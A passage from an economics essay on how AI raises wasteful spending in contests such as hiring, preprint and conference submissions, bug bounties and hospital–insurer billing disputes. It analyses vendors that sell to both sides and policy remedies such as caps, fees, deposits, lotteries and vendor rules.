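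Asdemir, Yurtseven and Yahya (2008), in *An Economic Model of Click Fraud in Publisher Networks*, found instead that better filtering benefits the search engine as well as advertisers and the websites that carry the advertisements, so the search engine has a reason to invest in it. Their model includes those websites as well, and the search engine wants to reward the honest ones.

A remark by Google's chief executive and a legal settlement, both in 2006, are weak evidence that the company deliberately allowed click fraud. The chief executive, Eric Schmidt, described the market's adjustment to false clicks as "a perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen". But a year earlier Google's finance chief had called for urgent action on click fraud and said it might threaten the business. Google paid $90 million to settle the lawsuit, which advertisers had brought. That was less than 1%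 of its revenue that year. Alexander Tuzhilin, the independent expert who examined Google's methods as part of the settlement, judged them reasonable.

Advertisers couldn't easily check a search engine's detection of false clicks for themselves. Wilbur and Zhu explain that a search engine that told advertisers exactly how it detected false clicks would also show fraudsters how to avoid detection. They suggested having a neutral outsider audit the detection software. AI vendors that sell detection have the same difficulty, since publishing a detector's methods makes it easier to evade.

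### Selling a tool and its countermeasure

Several companies that help people write with AI also sell software for spotting AI-written text. Grammarly, for example, offers an AI Detector that estimates how likely it is that parts of a document came from AI. In January 2026 it announced an AI Rewriter for students, which Pro subscribers can also open from inside the detector. Its site also advertises a Humanizer, which makes AI-assisted writing sound more natural.

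QuillBot promotes its own detector, and a user manual on the University of Hyderabad's library site lists that detector alongside a tool called Humanize AI. Quetext's *QuillBot AI Humanizer Review* presents Quetext's own humanizer as a better alternative and advertises Quetext's AI detection on the same page.

Students can use such a pair of tools to check a draft, rewrite the flagged passages and check again before handing it in. The forger who tested payslips on a lender's software did the same. An honest student who fears a false accusation also has a reason to pay for both. In March 2026 Chapman University gave all its students and staff access to Grammarly's AI agents (*Grammarly AI Agents Now Available to the Chapman Community*), so students and the staff who mark their work may have the same supplier. In 2025 Turnitin, which sells detection to universities, added a check for text altered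 by humanizers.

These pages show that the companies sell both kinds of tool, and that in Grammarly's case one leads to the other. They don't show that any company made its detector stricter to sell more rewriting. Grammarly says the rewriter is meant to help students meet their academic goals with integrity, and someone whose own writing reads stiffly may well want such a tool. An outsider could look for stronger evidence by running the same texts through several detectors and checking whether a company's detector flags far more human writing than its rivals' do, or passes text from its own rewriter much more often than text from other rewriters.

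Voice-cloning companies differ in whether they charge for detection. Resemble AI sells both voice cloning and software for detecting fake audio, so a rise in fakes could increase demand for its detection software. In 2023 ElevenLabs released a free checker that recognises audio made with its own software. The checker helps people trace misuse and may protect the company's reputation, but it brings in no direct revenue.

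Hiring platforms serve jobseekers and recruiters, who have opposing interests. LinkedIn sells jobseekers subscriptions that include AI writing help, and in 2024 it introduced an AI assistant that searches for and sorts candidates for recruiters. More applications make the recruiter's tool more useful. Freelancer.com went further by selling workers a writing tool that weakened the link between a good proposal and a job offer on its own site. It is unlikely to have wanted employers to hire badly, though, because it takes a commission on completed work and loses money when employers go elsewhere.

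### What holds vendors back

Customers can leave a contest that has become too wasteful. Employers can stop reading letters, and advertisers can stop buying clicks. In Vaccari's model, the vendor sells nothing if letters are no longer worth sending, which limits how uninformative it can make them. On Freelancer.com, the advantage from using the writing tool faded within two months, which removed much of the reason to pay for it.

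It is harder to leave a contest when the other side decides whether it happens. A hospital can't stop appealing while insurers keep denying its claims. Vendors to either side of a billing dispute are therefore less likely than a hiring platform to lose customers over wasteful spending.

Competition also weakens a vendor's incentive to provoke more spending, because rivals get much of the benefit. If a vendor supplies 30% of the AI in a contest and has a margin of 40%, it earns only $1.20 from each extra $10 spent on AI in the contest. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes competition pushing basic AI usage towards commodity prices. But vendors can keep a margin when customers would find it hard to move their data, software connections and past work to another supplier.

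Developers nevertheless have a strong reason to want more usage of every kind. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over about a decade, and must pay roughly 80% of that whether or not customers use the capacity. Prolonging a dispute is therefore most tempting when a developer has spare capacity, because in a shortage it could sell the same computing power to other customers.

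Fear of lawsuits and regulators should discourage the worst conduct, if someone can detect it. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate when it scored 53% in tests on general writing. That kind of claim is easy to test, but it would be much harder to prove that a company chose one product improvement over another to make customers compete harder.

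Some developers have also passed up sales, at least for a while, by giving defenders early access to models that could help attackers. This fits a concern for reputation or safety better than a wish to keep both sides spending.

### Selling the settlement

A vendor that serves both sides might earn more by ending the contest. In the example with a prize of 100, the hospital and the insurer each spend 25 and net 25. Suppose the vendor offers a system that divides the bills evenly without a contest and charges each side 20. Each side would net 30, and the vendor would collect 40 with almost no computing costs. It could charge each side up to 25 before they would prefer the contest.

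How attractive this is depends on the vendor's margin:

| Vendor's margin on usage | Profit from the contest | Most it could collect for a settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 |
| 40% | 20 | 50 |
| 90% | 45 | 50 |

A vendor has the most to gain from selling a settlement when it faces strong competition, and the least when it already keeps most of its customers' spending. In the table, the vendor supplies all the effort on both sides. A newcomer that earns nothing from the contest would have an even stronger reason than an established supplier to offer a settlement.

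Vendors could also change their incentives by charging for results. If a vendor takes 10% of whatever each side wins, it collects 10 from a prize of 100 however the two sides divide it. Extra appeals then cost the vendor money without raising its revenue. This works only if both sides pay the same percentage. A vendor that takes a share from the hospital alone, as billing firms do, still gains by helping the hospital fight.

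Peterson notes that OpenAI's finance chief has proposed charging for outcomes and licensing, so developers are considering such payments, though not specifically for settling disputes. OpenAI has also taken a stake in Thrive Holdings, which buys service businesses and introduces AI into them. Ownership could have the opposite effect from a neutral settlement fee, because a developer gains when a contestant it partly owns wins.

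The hospital and the insurer would also have to trust the vendor, and the contract would have to bind them, because once both had stopped spending on disputes, either could buy AI from a rival vendor and win nearly everything. The stronger side would demand more than half of the prize. If it expected to net 64 from a fight and its opponent expected to net 4, the vendor could divide the prize 80–20 and charge each side 16, but it would need to know their strengths to set those terms.

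Optum's pilot with the Cleveland Clinic is a step in this direction, though catching missing information early is easier than settling a real disagreement. A vendor that settled disagreements by formula would save the cost of arguing, but it might also underpay for treatments whose merits only become clear on appeal.

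## What would reduce the waste, and who would gain?

Few contests have a vendor offering to settle them, so the people who run them have had to act. In 2026, archives, conferences and software projects limited submissions or stopped paying for them. Most of these measures are only months old, and economic theory suggests some could backfire.

### Caps on effort

In an earlier example, a page limit cut each side's spending from 25 to 5. The two sides in that example were equally strong, and the result can reverse when they are not. Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, studied two lobbyists who both pay, with the prize going to whoever spends more. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the stronger lobbyist and 60 to the weaker one. Their formulas give these averages:

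| Cap on each side | Total spending | Stronger side wins | Stronger nets | Weaker nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 70% | 40 | 0 |
| 29 | 58 | 50% | 21 | 1 |
| 20 | 40 | 50% | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 50% | 45 | 25 |

Without a cap, the weaker side often spends little because it expects its rival to outspend it. A cap of 29 prevents that. The weaker side can then spend 29 for an even chance at a prize worth 60 to it, so both sides spend the maximum. Caps between 24 and 30 raise total spending, and lower caps reduce it. The stronger side gains only if the cap is below 10.

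AI makes a page limit more useful in this model. If a page costs 1 to write, a limit of 29 pages per side works like the cap of 29 and raises total spending from 48 to 58. If AI cuts the cost of a page to 0.1, the two sides together spend only 5.8 under the same limit. Without the limit they would still spend 48, and whoever decides the case would have to read 480 pages, up from 48 before AI.

But contestants can get round many caps. Kaplan and Wettstein, in their comment on *Caps on Political Lobbying*, cite the University of Oregon, which followed strict rules on recruiting college athletes but spent $3 million on a football locker room. They show that if contestants can exceed a cap at some extra cost, the cap lowers their bids but not their total costs. AI makes a page limit easy to get round, because an applicant can generate 50 versions of a two-page letter and send the best. The limit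 then saves the reader time but saves the applicants no money.

The result also depends on whether the decision-maker already favors one side. Pastine and Pastine's *Politician Preferences and Caps on Political Lobbying* models a politician who does. Once a cap binds, tightening it always reduces expected spending, but the cap also always helps the preferred side. An insurer that rules on appeals against its own denials is an extreme case of a biased judge, so a page limit on those appeals would probably save money but put patients at a disadvantage.

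### Limits on entries

A cap on each contestant's effort doesn't limit how many people compete. *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* argues that a mild cap can attract more lobbies and so raise total contributions, and reports evidence from American states consistent with this.

arXiv, the largest online archive of research papers that have not yet been through peer review, limits entries directly. Since 1 October 2026, each person has been able to submit two papers a month and have three under consideration at a time. Volunteers check the submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap and reports that arXiv received 40,363 papers in September, about twice as many as two years earlier. They generated almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators, or more than one for every five papers.

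Submissions still rose by about 4% in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). In 2024, they rose by about 18% between the same two months, so the limit may have slowed the growth. But one earlier year is a weak basis for comparison, and the total doesn't show whether the papers improved.

The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can take turns. Five co-authors could submit ten papers a month. The limit should still restrain someone working alone with an AI model, who may be the main problem. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Other authors can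 wait days or weeks as a result, so they gain if the limit works.

arXiv's submission limit hurts productive researchers. Avasthi (2026) objects that the number of volunteers now determines how much science enters the record. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, which makes it riskier to submit something unusual. arXiv's other response, a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI text, avoids penalising careful authors, but someone has to find the offenders first. One critic called the ban welcome but unenforceable (Inside Higher Ed, 2026).

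STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, set stricter rules for 2027. Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions, so co-authors can't get around the limit by taking turns. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the two previous conferences received about 800 submissions each and predicts 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without a limit. STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions. Even with only one reader per paper, each of the 99 committee members would have about 17 to read.

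The five-paper limit may have stopped only a few very prolific authors, since the number of papers can double without anyone writing more than five. STOC also adds to arXiv's load by requiring authors to post every paper there before its 2 November deadline. Many would have done so anyway, but the rule could account for part of arXiv's October rise.

Admitting fewer people can also make each of them work harder. Under Tullock's formula, cutting the field from ten contestants to two reduces total spending from 90% of the prize to 50%. But in *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025), where contestants differ in ability, total effort rises as the organiser admits fewer people, and with one prize it is highest when two take part. A funder that shortlists applicants may therefore have less to read without saving applicants much work overall.

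### Fees, deposits and withdrawn rewards

An entry fee can reduce waste because the organiser keeps the money. Suppose the prize is 100 and preparing the paperwork costs 1. As shown earlier, ten people enter and together spend 100 on effort and paperwork. If the organiser also charges a fee of 24, only two can enter and break even. They spend 50 on effort and 2 on paperwork, and the organiser collects 48. Contestants as a group net nothing in either case, so the entire gain goes to the organiser. In practice, a fee also keeps out people who can't afford it, however strong their application.

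A refundable deposit is less harsh on good applicants. Many software companies and projects pay a bounty to anyone who reports a security flaw. Suppose the bounty is $500, and an AI-written report costs $1 to produce and has a 5% chance of being right. Sending one earns $24 on average, so people will send as many as they can. If senders forfeit a $26 deposit when a report is wrong, they lose money on average and should stop. A careful researcher who is right 60% of the time would, on average, lose about $10 per report in deposits but earn $300 in bounties.

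Earlier proposals to charge for email needed a payment system that everyone used, whereas bounty platforms already pay their users. But a company that keeps the deposits on rejected reports has a reason to reject good ones. An independent body could hold the deposits to avoid this.

Several projects have instead reduced or withdrawn the reward. curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that bounties gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". According to the Russian news item *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), the share of reports that described a real flaw had fallen from more than 15% to less than 5%. The security team therefore went from checking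 about seven reports for each real flaw to at least 20.

curl also moved its reports to a different website, GitHub, and moved them back in March, according to *curl security moves again* (2026), which calls the first move a mistake. It still paid nothing for them. Even so, the team was so overloaded that it took no security reports at all in July, and it reopened on 3 August. Ending the reward was therefore not enough to bring the work down to a manageable level. One reason may be that people also report flaws to build a reputation, which costs the project nothing to award but still attracts reports.

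Larger companies have made similar changes. GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes in July (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In October, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its products through its open-source software bounty because invalid AI-generated reports had overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026).

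These changes also penalise people who send good reports. TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) notes that Google's pause stops payments to capable researchers. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* reports that Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, knows of more than a hundred good reports made with AI's help. A private scheme could keep paying researchers with a good record, but newcomers would then struggle to build one. Researchers who can't sell a flaw to the software's maker might instead sell it to an attacker, which would put the public at risk.

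### Judging something AI can't easily supply

STOC also asks authors to show that they understand their papers. Each submission needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author, visible on screen, explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, and STOC drops any paper without a video.

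The video restores a signal in Spence's sense, because it takes about an hour for someone who did the work and much longer for someone who has to learn the subject first. But authors could still read out a script that a model wrote, and viewers can't ask them questions. The committee also publishes all submissions with their authors' names, which makes people answerable for poor work but may lead reviewers to favour famous authors. STOC will announce its decisions in February 2027, so the effect on quality is still unknown.

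Employers can use supervised work trials in the same way, although in Vaccari's model a moderately demanding trial can leave them knowing less once vendors respond. They can also check a random sample of applicants thoroughly. In the earlier hiring example, a weak applicant who passes for a strong one gains 40. If the employer checks one applicant in ten, cheating is worthwhile unless the penalty for getting caught exceeds 360. Few employers can impose such a penalty on a stranger, who can apply elsewhere.

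Random checks suit contestants who keep coming back, such as hospitals. Suppose a hospital adds a diagnosis to 10,000 bills and earns an extra $1,000 on each. An insurer picks 200 of these bills at random, has doctors compare them with the patients' charts and finds that 60 are unsupported. It can reclaim 30% of the $10 million, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. At $100 a chart, the audit costs $20,000, and it would cost the same if AI doubled the number of bills. Medicare already extrapolates from samples in some of its audits.

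Such an audit saves money only if both sides accept the standard for a valid diagnosis, and they often disagree about it. It also can't help with codes that are accurate but make no difference to treatment. If the hospital only has to repay what it wrongly received, it loses nothing by submitting invalid codes, so the insurer also needs to charge a penalty.

Organisers can also stop rewarding small differences in quality. For one class of grants, the British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, now picks at random among the proposals that meet its standard. The Swiss National Science Foundation may draw lots between proposals that tie at the cut-off, according to Valvassori Bolgè.

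Suppose 100 equally able researchers compete for ten grants worth 100 each. If judges rank the proposals perfectly and fund the best ten, the applicants together spend 1,000, the full value of the grants. If a lottery instead picks among adequate proposals, which cost 3 each to write, the applicants spend 300 and each nets 7 on average. Nobody gains by doing more than the minimum, so if AI cuts that cost to 0.3, the applicants keep the saving instead of spending it on better proposals.

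The saving could attract more applicants. If each application cost 0.3, it would be worth applying until there were about 3,300 applicants. Together they would again spend 1,000, and the funder would have 33 times as much to read. A lottery therefore works best with a limit on who can apply and how often.

The funder also has to set a modest standard. Valvassori Bolgè proves that a funder who wants the most total effort, and can measure effort accurately enough, should choose a minimum standard followed by a lottery, because the lottery draws in people who would otherwise stay out. In the example, a standard that costs 10 to meet makes the applicants spend the full 1,000 in total.

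### Ending the argument

A hospital and an insurer would have little to dispute if both had to use the same software rules for deciding which treatments qualify. The federal rule on prior authorisation doesn't go that far. Shared criteria would save both sides money and spare patients some delays. Vendors that charge for usage would lose business. Patients whose unusual needs the criteria didn't cover would also be worse off, unless they could still appeal to a person.

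The two sides could also end up fighting over who writes the criteria. In Tullock's model, one contest over $50 million uses up $25 million, the same as 500 contests over $100,000 each. Shared rules therefore save money only if effort affects the outcome less when people write the rules than when they argue over individual bills. That is plausible if an independent panel reviews medical evidence in public, but less so if the two industries negotiate in private. Attackers won't follow shared rules, so cybersecurity needs other remedies, such as the pooled warnings discussed earlier.

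A common adjudicator might also reduce the waste. Since 2022, American doctors and insurers who disagree about the price of certain out-of-network care have been able to go to an arbitrator, who must choose one side's offer. In roughly the first year they filed more than 330,000 disputes, almost 14 times the government's forecast. Doctors and their billing firms started most of the cases and won most of the decisions. The loser pays the arbitrator's fee, but that doesn't deter a side that expects to win. An adjudicator can therefore raise the total cost of disputes even if it makes each one cheaper, and AI that prepares the paperwork would add to this risk.

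Simpler payment formulas leave the two sides less to fight over. Since 2014 Maryland has set most of its hospitals' revenue in advance, so a hospital there gains much less from adding a diagnosis to a bill. Evidence from other countries also suggests that payment rules affect administrative spending. David Himmelstein and colleagues found in 2014 that administration took about 25% of hospital spending in the United States but about 12% in Canada and Scotland, where hospitals mostly receive overall budgets. Those countries differ from the United States in many other ways. A hospital with a fixed budget can also save money by treating people less, so patients would need some protection, such as published waiting times.

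### Rules for vendors

Governments could also act on the firms that sell to both sides. The earlier pricing example, with a prize of 100, gives an idea of who would gain. It starts with a single vendor that charges both a usage price and an access fee. Computing costs 1 per unit, and contestants can use staff instead at 10 per unit.

| Policy | Each contestant nets | Vendors' profit | Tax revenue | Computing used up |
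|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 5.3 | 72.7 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Ban the access fee | 25 | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| Bring in competing vendors | 25 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Competing vendors and a usage tax of just under 9 | 25 | 0 | 45 | 5 |

Competition between AI vendors helps these contestants only by removing the access fee. If there is no fee, competition cuts the usage price from 10 to 1, but the money that was the vendor's profit then goes to extra computing. Lower AI prices alone are therefore a poor policy goal for contests of this kind. They are a good goal for almost everything else people do with AI, which is a strong reason against protecting a monopoly just to reduce computing in disputes.

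Banning access fees looks better than competition in the table, but the ban would be hard to enforce because a vendor could require a minimum purchase or sell the AI as part of a larger package. Under the ban, the vendor would also charge its other customers, who aren't in any contest, ten times what the computing costs.

The tax saves as much computing as the ban and gives the profit to the public. But a tax authority can't easily tell an appeal letter from medical research, so it would probably have to tax both. Contestants could avoid the tax by running open-weight models on their own machines. In contests where extra effort soon stops helping, contestants keep much of the saving from cheaper AI, so a tax would hurt them. A charge for each filing would be better targeted because it would apply only to the contest.

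A milder measure would be to require vendors to disclose whether they or a sister company also serve a customer's opponents, whether both sides get the same version of the product, and who can see the customer's data. This would help a hospital choose between billing firms, but it would be of little help in choosing a general-purpose model, since any large developer may have customers on both sides.

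Regulators could also require firms to keep the two businesses separate. In 2002 the United States barred accounting firms from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, because an auditor who wants consulting work has a reason to be lenient. A similar rule could stop an insurance group from selling billing software to hospitals. But such a rule could prevent useful co-operation, such as Optum's pilot of a system that checks prescriptions against the insurer's rules before doctors submit them. A narrower rule could allow these projects but bar the insurer from using a hospital's data to decide that hospital's claims.

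A duty to sell to both sides on equal terms would rule out exclusive deals. In the example, this would protect the side that would otherwise go without AI, but it would also raise the two sides' total spending from about 17 to 50.
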